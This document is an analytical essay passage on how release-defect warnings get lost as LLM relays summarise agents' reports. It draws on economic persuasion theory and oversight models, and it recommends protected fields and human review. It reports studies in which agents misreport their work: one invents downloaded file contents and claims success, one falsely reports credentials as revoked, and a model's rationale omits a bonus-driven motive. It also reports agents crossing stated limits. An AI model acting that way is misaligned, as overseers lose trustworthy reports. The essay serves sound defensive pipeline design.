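Tsakas and Tsakas show that in this game the sender does better with more messages to choose from. Suppose there are three possible reports, two incriminating and one clearing, and that the clerk's errors fall equally on the two wrong ones. A guilty defendant's report now arrives as a clearing one only 5% of the time, because half of the errors replace one incriminating report with the other. The limit rises to 57%. The labels for a release warning should likewise be chosen so that the relay's likely errors don't change the decision. If a summariser often turns "critical" into "severe" but hardly ever into "minor", the manager should halt the release on either "critical" or "severe".

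Extra noise can help a sender whose channel is already noisy. Suppose a second clerk changes one third of the first clerk's clearing reports into incriminating ones. The prosecutor now incriminates only the guilty and gets convictions in 56% of cases, up from 54%. The second clerk recovers some guilty defendants whose reports the first clerk had reversed, which the prosecutor couldn't do because he acts before the reversal. An earlier working paper, Tsakas and Tsakas (2018), *Noisy Persuasion*, adds that more noise can't help when the two channels have a similar basic structure. For example, raising the first clerk's error rate from 10% to 20% lowers the limit.

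A sender who can commit to a signaling rule never does better with a noisy channel than with a perfect one. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, point out that such a sender could always build the same noise into the rule.

Errors can also occur before the message exists. In *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023), a platform sees only an imperfect prediction of the state and bases its signals on that. The signalling rules it can use are therefore equivalent to only some of those available to a sender who sees the true state. The release pipeline has errors of both kinds.

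### Several decisions through one narrow channel

Le Treust and Tomala ask how much a sender can achieve when it faces many similar decisions and a limited channel. The channel's capacity C is the largest mutual information that its input and output can share, however the sender uses it. With k messages for n independent decisions, they prove that the sender's average payoff is at most the value of this problem:

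maximise Σ λₘ v_S(qₘ), subject to Σ λₘ qₘ = prior and H(prior) − Σ λₘ H(qₘ) ≤ kC/n

Here λₘ is the share of cases in which the reader's belief is qₘ, and H is the uncertainty in bits. The first constraint is the usual requirement that posteriors average to the prior. The second limits the information per decision to the channel's capacity, which no sender can exceed because of the data-processing inequality. With enough decisions, the sender can get arbitrarily close to the bound, but only by coding them together.

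In their example, a firm has many projects, half of them good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 from a bad one, so they approve a project only if it is good with probability at least 7/8. The firm wants as many approvals as possible, but can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects.

| What the firm does | Share of projects approved |
|---|---|
| Describes half of the projects and ignores the rest | 2/7 (28.6%) |
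| Uses one message for each pair of projects | 1/3 (33.3%) |
| Codes a very large number of projects together | up to 51.9% |
| Has a message for every project | 4/7 (57.1%) |

For each pair of projects, the firm always sends the favourable message when both are good, sends it one time in six when only one is good, and never sends it when both are bad. The message appears in a third of cases. When it does, each project is good with probability exactly 7/8, so the investors approve both.

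The same theory gives the minimum number of messages the release pipeline would need for each release. If three relays each flip 10% of messages, 24.4% arrive flipped, which leaves a capacity of 0.198 bits per message. The first model flags 18% of releases, so each verdict contains 0.680 bits of information. Getting these verdicts through almost without error would therefore take at least 3.4 messages per release. Reaching that minimum would require coding hundreds of releases together, which wouldn't help a manager who has to decide about a single release today. The calculation also assumes that each message is flipped independently, but a relay that misreads a particular sentence may misread it every time.

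### When nobody has committed to a rule

Some economic work seems to suggest that biased or noisy intermediaries help communication. Most of it concerns cheap talk, where the sender is not bound by a rule. An example by Farrell, used in *Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020), shows how noise can help in that setting. Two states are equally likely, and the reader chooses among three actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the reader's.

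| State | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the reader believed the sender, it would choose *a* in the first state and *c* in the second. But in the second state the sender would claim to be in the first, because it gets 1 from *a* and 0 from *c*. The reader knows this, so it ignores the sender and always chooses *b*, for a payoff of 2.

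A mediator between the sender and the reader can make honesty worthwhile by blurring the sender's report. If the sender reports the second state, the mediator recommends b. If it reports the first, the mediator recommends a or b with equal probability. In the second state, honesty now gives the sender 2 and lying gives it 1.5. In the first, honesty gives 1 and lying gives 0. The sender therefore tells the truth in both states, and the reader follows the recommendations and averages 2.25.

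In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) shows that a mediator with its own aims can do this too. However far apart the expert's and the reader's preferences are, some strategic mediator serves the reader as well as the best neutral one. In *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, Ivanov (2014) identifies cases where mediation benefits the reader even though every equilibrium of direct cheap talk is uninformative. These results concern a mediator chosen for its bias, so we can infer little from them about a summariser with whatever bias it happens to have.

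Chains of intermediaries are less promising. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) find in *Hierarchical cheap talk* that, in equilibria where nobody randomises, intermediaries can't improve communication and their order makes no difference. Both conclusions can fail once participants randomise.

A designer who has frozen the first model and published its error rates doesn't need noise to keep its reports honest, because the reporting rule is already fixed. Cheap talk describes the situation better when the first model has a stake in the decision and nothing constrains what it reports. Even then, adding noise would be a poor first step for a designer who can retrain or replace that model.

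### Two separate paths

The relays so far form a single line, so any one of them can alter every message. Laclau and colleagues prove that a sender without a direct link to the reader can get messages through reliably, whatever the intermediaries want, if and only if the sender and reader are connected by two paths that share no intermediary. If every message has to pass through the same relay, that relay can send what it would have sent in a different state, and the reader can't tell the difference.

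Sending copies down several paths and taking a majority vote isn't always enough. Laclau and colleagues let a different intermediary cheat at each stage, so with three paths, two of the copies could arrive wrong, each altered at a different stage. Their solution uses two-way communication, so that the sender can see what the intermediaries pass on. With one intermediary on each path, it works as follows.

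1. The sender gives the message to both intermediaries at once.
2. In each of the next five rounds, each intermediary repeats the message to the sender and the reader, along with a fresh random number that serves as a key.
3. If the sender sees an intermediary send a false message, it announces the name of that intermediary, the round and the key. The other intermediary repeats this accusation to the reader in every later round.
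4. If both intermediaries ever send the same message in the same round, the reader accepts it. Otherwise the reader believes an intermediary that has sent the same message three times, unless the other has delivered an accusation with the correct key for the first of those times.

At most one intermediary cheats in any round, so at least one of them is honest in three of the five rounds. An intermediary that sends a false message three times can't also stop the other from delivering the accusation in time. A false accusation fails because the accuser would have to guess a key it never saw. Besides resending the message, the sender therefore uses the honest path to show which version is false.

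Longer paths need many more rounds, up to 1 + (N − 3)(2N − 3), where N counts everyone on the two paths, including the sender and the reader. If the release pipeline had a second chain of three relays, N would be 8 and the protocol could take up to 66 rounds. Hardly any pipeline would run the full protocol, but a second path can be useful in simpler forms.

For language models, the weakest assumption is that at most one intermediary goes wrong in a round, because relays built on the same model may make the same mistake. The reader would then receive two matching false messages and accept them. Separate paths protect against this only if their relays tend to make different mistakes.

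### Evidence that language models shade reports

Few published studies seem to measure how language-model relays slant another agent's message towards a goal. The closest studies test advisers, or agents that report on their own work.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests whether a model's recommendation follows the financial interests of the executive it reports to. In one trial, the chief executive's bonus depended on an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. In its reasoning, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lifting income above the target. The rationale it delivered omitted both this calculation and a remark in the reasoning that the bonus should not be the main driver. The paper notes that this single example can't establish why the reasoning and the rationale differ. For a release manager reading the rationale, the effect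 would be the same as if the model had hidden its motive, because they would see no sign that anyone's bonus had played a part.

*DecepEval* (2026) finds more deceptive reports from agents under pressure than from agents in neutral conditions in all three of its tasks. In one case, an agent couldn't reach a resource it needed because its tool calls failed. It recognised that it didn't know whether certain credentials were still valid, but reported their revocation as complete. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) finds similar behaviour in all 11 agents tested, without any pressure from the user. In its example, an agent that couldn't download a file invented the contents, saved them and reported success.

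These agents were covering up gaps in their own work. A relay may not have that motive, since a summariser that drops someone else's flag has no failure of its own to hide. The studies are therefore good evidence that a subagent's report may not match what the subagent did, but weak evidence about how the next relay will treat that report.

A designer can test this directly, and the set-up in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) would be easy to adapt. A model learns how many stars a cake deserves and has to choose what to tell the baker. The system prompt gives it the goal of either being accurate or making the baker feel good. Because the true rating is known, any difference between the answers comes from the goal.

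For the release pipeline, the designer could give the summariser identical reports under two prompts, telling it in one that a flag halts the release and in the other that a flag only adds a log entry. If it drops flags equally often under both, treating it as a fixed channel is reasonable, at least for that change of policy. If it drops more when a flag would halt the release, it is responding to the consequences. About 140 flags per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the drop rate from 5% to 15%. A second test could keep the consequences the same and tell the summariser in only one prompt that its team has to ship by Friday.

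Neither comparison would show whether the summariser has a goal in any deeper sense, because a model could learn from ordinary office writing that people mention problems less often before a deadline. The designer can use the result either way. The error rates depend on deadlines and policies, so the designer has to measure them under the ones that will apply when the pipeline runs.

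## Choosing where the designer takes back control

The designer can tell from measured error rates which relay damages the warning. The designer's options for fixing it depend on who controls that part of the pipeline, and several parties usually share control.

| Party | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the first model | Its training, and so when it flags and how it words a flag | What later stages do with the flag |
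| Developer of a relay | The relay's training, and any software supplied with it that shortens messages | Which messages the relay receives and what its prompt asks for |
| Deployer | Prompts, the order of stages, what each stage sees, what software copies | The weights of models it rents |
| Release manager | The threshold for halting, which records to open, whether to accept an incomplete page | Anything that happened before the page arrived |

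In the release example, the software company is both designer and deployer, so it can change nearly everything except the weights. A company that sells the first model to others has less control. It can train the model to put the flag in a separate field with a fixed meaning, and it can publish error rates, but a customer's summariser may still leave the field out. The manager can't restore a lost flag but can refuse to treat a page as clean when the page doesn't show whether the first model reported anything.

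### Published rules for relayed messages

Approvals travel through the same relays as warnings. A subagent might report that the release manager has agreed to ship, and the agent receiving the report has to decide whether to act on it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that a Claude model directing subagents acts as their operator (normally the business that deploys the model) or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. The lead agent should treat whatever the subagents send back as information and not simply obey any instructions in it. If a message in a user's turn claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust without verification, but can be less wary if the message asks for more caution.

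For the release pipeline, this suggests that an agent can act on a relayed "halt" without proof but should check a relayed "approved". That is an inference, because the passage is about false claims of authority in a conversation, not approvals passed between agents. Under these rules, a mistake can also gain authority. If a lead agent wrongly believes the manager has approved the release and tells a subagent to deploy it, the instruction comes from the subagent's own operator.

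OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs the company's models to follow a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Ranking instructions determines which one takes priority when they conflict, but it can't establish whether the manager really gave an approval that another agent relays.

These documents state what the companies intend, not how often the models comply. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and expects to give more detailed guidance on systems with several models. In the workplace tasks described earlier, agents crossed a limit in 9.3% of runs even though the limit was in their context. A designer who wants to know how often a lead agent acts on relayed approvals that no record supports has to measure it, for example by sending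 the agent 60 reports of such approvals. If it acts on none of them, the rate is probably below 5%.

A safer option than relying on the rule is for the manager to record approvals in the release system and for software to check for one before deploying anything. A relaying agent that invents or misreads an approval then can't ship a release, even if the next agent believes it.

### Removing relays

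Removing a relay is the most direct way to avoid its errors, and it also saves the tokens the relay would use. However, the pipeline loses whatever useful work the relay did.

In Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate browsing test, so much of the benefit may have come from doing more work, which doesn't require agents to rewrite each other's findings. Anthropic also noted that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does. The models have changed since these mid-2025 results, but the results give no strong reason to put three relays between a code inspection and a manager.

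A designer should first consider removing relays that only reword or condense. In the release pipeline, the first model could write the subagent's report itself. The summariser may have to stay if there are too many reports for one person to read, and the reviewing model should stay if it runs tests. Shortening the chain reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because even one remaining relay can drop the flag.

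### A field that only software copies

A protected field is a part of the report that software copies and no relay can edit. In the release pipeline, the first model would finish each inspection by filling in a short form with whether it found a serious defect (yes, no or unknown), how probable the defect is, how severe it would be and where it is in the code. Software checks that the form is complete and stores it under the release's identifier. The relays write their texts as before, and software prints the stored form above the prose when it assembles the manager's page.

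The reviewing model may have good reason to disagree with the flag, so it needs a separate field for its objection. The manager then sees both the original finding and the objection. If the reviewing model could overwrite the flag, the manager would see only the outcome and couldn't tell a corrected error from a lost warning.

This takes some engineering and a few dozen tokens. Copying adds practically no errors, so a flag still means a 50% risk after any number of hops, though the field can't make the flag more reliable. If the first model crashes or reaches its limit without leaving a form, software should print "no report".

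Combining several forms can also cause trouble, though less obviously. Suppose ten workers each inspect a tenth of the code, and software flags the release if any of them raises a flag. If each worker catches 90% of defects in its part and independently raises a false alarm on 10% of sound parts, the software flags 65% of sound releases. A release flagged on the manager's page then has only a 14% chance of containing a defect, even though the software copied every form perfectly. The rule for combining forms is part of the signalling rule, so the designer has to measure error rates for the whole release.

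Software can also enforce the field. Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* that limits on agents belong in the software that runs them, not in prompts or later audits. The proposed design checks each action before, during and after it runs, and sends some cases to people. In the release pipeline, a check before deployment could block any release whose form is missing or reports a serious defect that the manager hasn't yet ruled on.

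Besanson tested the design in a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The design allowed no violations of its strictest rules when the checks captured those rules exactly, and violations rose with the checks' error rate. These results are close to what the design guarantees by construction, and the simulation contained no warning that had to reach a person. They do point to the remaining weakness of a protected field: software enforces whatever the designer wrote, including a definition of "serious defect" that omits an important kind of defect.

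### Files, links and direct alerts

Some findings are too long for a field. Anthropic recommends that subagents save these in files and send the coordinator only a short reference, to limit the "game of telephone". The coordinator then can't paraphrase the result and doesn't use tokens copying it. Anthropic considers the method especially suitable for code, reports and data visualisations. It gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because content can't be lost in rewriting if no model rewrites the file.

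The method protects the content of a finding but doesn't ensure that it reaches the manager. If the summariser omits the reference, the file is intact but the manager has nothing pointing to it. The reference therefore belongs in the protected field. It should also point to a fixed version of the file, because a later run might overwrite the evidence for an earlier flag.

A link to the original record also helps only if someone opens it. After three hops that each delete 20% of flags, about 908 of 1,000 releases arrive with a clean page, and 44 of these are defective releases that the first model had flagged. A manager who opened the records behind a random tenth of the clean pages would find about four of the 44. The link is far more useful when the page shows which records to open. The repair rule described earlier covers where to show the original to a model instead of a person.

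The first model can also alert the manager directly, by email or in the release system. The alert arrives sooner this way, and it arrives even if the summariser fails and no page appears. This also satisfies the two-path theorem, which requires a second route that shares no relay with the first. But the manager gets each alert without the context that later stages add, and ten workers that find the same fault may send ten alerts. With 180 flags per 1,000 releases, half of them false, a manager may soon stop reading them carefully. Direct alerts are therefore best for findings that can't wait, such as a migration that is about to destroy customer data.

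### When another look adds evidence

Copying the flag preserves what the first model found. To learn more than that, the pipeline needs new evidence, and Ao and colleagues prove in their Corollary 9 which kinds of checking can provide it. Let M be everything available at the final stage and W the result of an additional check. For every bounded loss,

V(M, W) ≤ V(M)

where V is again the lowest expected loss that any decision rule could achieve. A reader who has both can always ignore W, so the check can't hurt an ideal reader. The inequality is strict for at least one decision if W carries information about the state that M lacks. If W depends only on M and on chance, the two sides are equal for every decision.

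A reviewing model that rereads the summary and writes "confirmed" is an example of the case of equality. Its confirmation may still help a reader who overlooked something, but it gives an ideal reader no reason to change the estimated risk. Running the code can give that reader a reason, because the result depends on the release itself.

Ao and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of question. They invented 200 entities and asked GPT-4.1 mini about them. It answered 24.3% correctly on its own, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% with a tool for looking the entities up. On the general-knowledge questions from their other experiments, it scored 90.7% on its own and 87.2% with access to Wikipedia. (A caption in the paper instead reports a 3.8-point gain from the tool on these questions.) Two specialists scored 89.8% whether they used different search tools or both used Wikipedia.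 The model could only guess at the invented entities without the tool, so the jump demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how much a test would add to a code review.

New evidence doesn't always change a decision, either. Suppose a test fails on 60% of defective releases and 20% of sound ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first model and the relays. The table shows the risk after each result, for a manager who receives the original flag and for one who receives it after three hops that each flip 10% of messages.

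| What the manager reads | Before the test | Test fails | Test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flag | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Original clean report | 1.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Flag after three hops | 21% | 44% | 12% |
| Clean page after three hops | 4.4% | 12% | 2.3% |

With the original message, the manager halts every flagged release and ships the rest whatever the test shows, so this test adds nothing. After three hops, the test becomes useful because a flag and a failed test together justify a halt, which lowers the loss from 233 to 188 per 1,000 releases. Copying the original flag would lower it to 113 without any test. A designer should therefore preserve existing evidence before gathering more, and then choose a test accurate enough to change what the manager does.

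The test result is also a message, so a later relay can lose it if the reviewing model reports it in prose. The testing software should instead write it into its own field.

### Which cases deserve a person's time

The last resort for a doubtful case is a thorough review by a person, such as an engineer who spends an afternoon on the code. Theorem 10 in Ao and colleagues identifies the cases that deserve one. For information H, let R_a(H) be the expected loss from the best automatic decision and R_h(H) the expected loss from review, including the reviewer's time, delay and errors. The lowest achievable loss is

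E[min(R_a(H), R_h(H))]

so each case should go to review only if R_a(H) is larger than R_h(H). The proof compares the two options for each possible H separately. No policy can do better than the smaller number in any case, and a policy that always picks the smaller number reaches the limit.

In the earlier example, the first model separates firm flags from tentative ones. Suppose that a review has a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from a needless halt. If the probability of a defect is q, shipping has an expected loss of 7q/3 and halting has an expected loss of 1 − q. Both exceed 0.2 when q is between 8.6% and 80%, so only those cases should go to an engineer.

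| First model's report | Releases per 1,000 | Risk | Loss per release without review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm flag | 90 | 83% | 0.17 | Halt |
| Tentative flag | 90 | 17% | 0.39 | Review |
| No flag | 820 | 1.2% | 0.03 | Ship |

The total loss is 56 per 1,000 releases, compared with 73 without any review. Reviewing all 180 flagged releases would raise the loss to 59, and reviewing every release would raise it to 200. Ao and colleagues therefore reject escalation rules that depend on how many stages have run or on disagreement alone. Two models may disagree about a cosmetic fault, and five may agree on a release that still carries a 40% risk.

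The rule can use only the information that reaches the point of decision. After three deleting hops, a clean page means a 5.9% risk, which is below the 8.6% threshold, so the release ships without review even if the first model flagged it. Software should therefore apply the rule to the first model's form, before any relay can remove the reason for escalating.

### A reviewer who gets tired

In Theorem 10, the loss from reviewing one release doesn't depend on how many others the engineer has reviewed that day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. In Turan's model, a person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

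r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. A failed review lets a dangerous action through.

Turan combined this model with real risk scores, which simple rules and a language model had assigned to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Many of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically. Turan set the penalty for the worst misses at 50 times that for a needless review. As a result, sending nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty when the reviewer never tired, but fatigue changed this result.

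| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The choice of cases can matter a lot in the release pipeline. Suppose one engineer with a capacity of 50 reviews all 180 flags in random order. The formula gives an average reliability of 51%, so the engineer catches about 46 of the 90 defects. If the company instead halts automatically on the 90 firm flags and the engineer reviews only the tentative ones, average reliability rises to 82%. The engineer then catches about 12 of the 15 defects among the tentative flags, and the automatic halts stop the other 75. In total, the company catches about 87 defects instead of about 46, but 15 of the automatic halts are needless.

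Turan chose the shape of these fatigue curves rather than measuring it on people, and the harm from excessive escalation follows from that choice. The exact percentages are therefore of little use to a designer. A designer can instead test for fatigue by planting known defects early and late in a reviewer's queue and comparing how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches fewer of the late ones, the deployer can also spread the reviews over more days or people.

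People may also disagree about what justifies a halt. Turan had a language model play three different characters and label the 125 actions as each one. The pragmatic character called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Characters played by a model are weak evidence about engineers, but the disagreement is a reason to write down what counts as a serious defect before anyone starts reviewing.

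Questions from agents also use up the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how hard it is to get an agent to pause neither too often nor too rarely. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. That is reasonable for a single agent, but a deployer who runs many should count their questions in the reviewer's workload.

### Voting at every hop

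Redundancy can reduce errors without a person. Suppose a chain has five hops and each relay flips 10% of messages. A flag that passes through single relays ends up meaning a 16.0% risk. With three relays at every hop, software can take a majority vote and send the result to the next three. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so the error rate per hop is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

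After five such hops, a flag indicates a 30.8% risk, just high enough for the manager to halt. The company could instead run three separate chains of five relays and vote once at the end. This also takes 15 relay calls, but a flag then indicates only a 19.8% risk. Voting at every hop works better because it corrects errors while they are still rare. With a single final vote, each chain gives the wrong message 33.6% of the time by the fifth hop, so two of the three are often wrong together.

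Information theorists study the same problem in line networks, which are chains of noisy links joined by nodes that can process what they receive. Sending three copies and taking a majority vote is the simplest error-correcting code, and voting at every hop means decoding and re-encoding at every node. The error rate per hop falls roughly exponentially with the number of copies, so a few more copies support a much longer chain.

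| Relays voting at each hop | Error rate per hop | Risk after a flag, five hops | Longest chain that keeps the risk above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16.0% | 1 hop |
| 3 | 2.8% | 30.8% | 5 hops |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42.0% | 17 hops |
| 7 | 0.27% | 47.1% | 56 hops |

The voting rule should fit the type of error. If relays delete 20% of flags and never add any, software should keep a flag whenever any of the three relays keeps it. After five hops, 86% of defective releases then arrive with a flag, compared with 52% under majority voting and 29.5% with single relays. Keeping a flag on a single vote would be a bad choice for relays that flip messages, because each hop would add a flag to 27% of clean reports.

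These figures assume that the relays at a hop err independently, but copies of one model may not. If half of each relay's errors are shared by all three, a flag after five hops of majority voting means only a 22% risk. The 30.8% figure drops below the threshold if just 4% or so of errors are shared. Using models from different developers may help, but they could still have a weakness in common, so the designer has to count how often they fail on the same message.

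Software that can read three versions of a flag well enough to count votes can also copy the original, which is more accurate than voting and takes less compute. Voting is more useful where a stage has to make a judgement, for example when three reviewing models inspect the code and decide whether a defect is real.

### An order of choice for the release pipeline

The next table compares expected loss per 1,000 releases in the original three-hop pipeline when relays flip 10% of messages and when they delete 20% of flags. The manager knows how the relays behave and always takes the better action.

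| Change | Flipping relays | Deleting relays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 172 |
| Remove one relay | 233 | 157 |
| Remove two relays | 204 | 137 |
| Three relays at each hop, majority vote | 185 | 147 |
| Three relays at each hop, keep any flag | not suitable | 116 |
| Copy the original flag in a protected field | 113 | 113 |
| Copy it with its firm or tentative label | 73 | 73 |

Removing one flipping relay does not help here, because a flag after two hops still means less than a 30% risk. The protected field gives the largest improvement for the least money, which suggests the following order for a company that controls its own pipeline.

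1. Print the first model's form on the manager's page, including its probability, and show a missing form as "no report". Have software block deployment until the manager has ruled on any serious defect.
2. Save the full finding in a file that no relay can change, and put the link in the form.
3. Remove relays that neither shorten the reading nor examine anything new.
4. Add a test on the code if some results would change the manager's decision, and have software record the result.
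5. Send a release to an engineer when the remaining risk justifies the cost, up to a daily number that the engineer can review carefully.
6. Reserve direct alerts for defects that could do damage before the manager reads the page.
7. Use voting for judgements that software can't make, after checking that the models tend to make different mistakes.

A deployer who can't change the software has to start further down the list. The best substitute for the protected field is to instruct every relay to repeat the form word for word and to test regularly whether they do. A developer who sells only the first model can supply the form, an explanation of each entry and the error rates.
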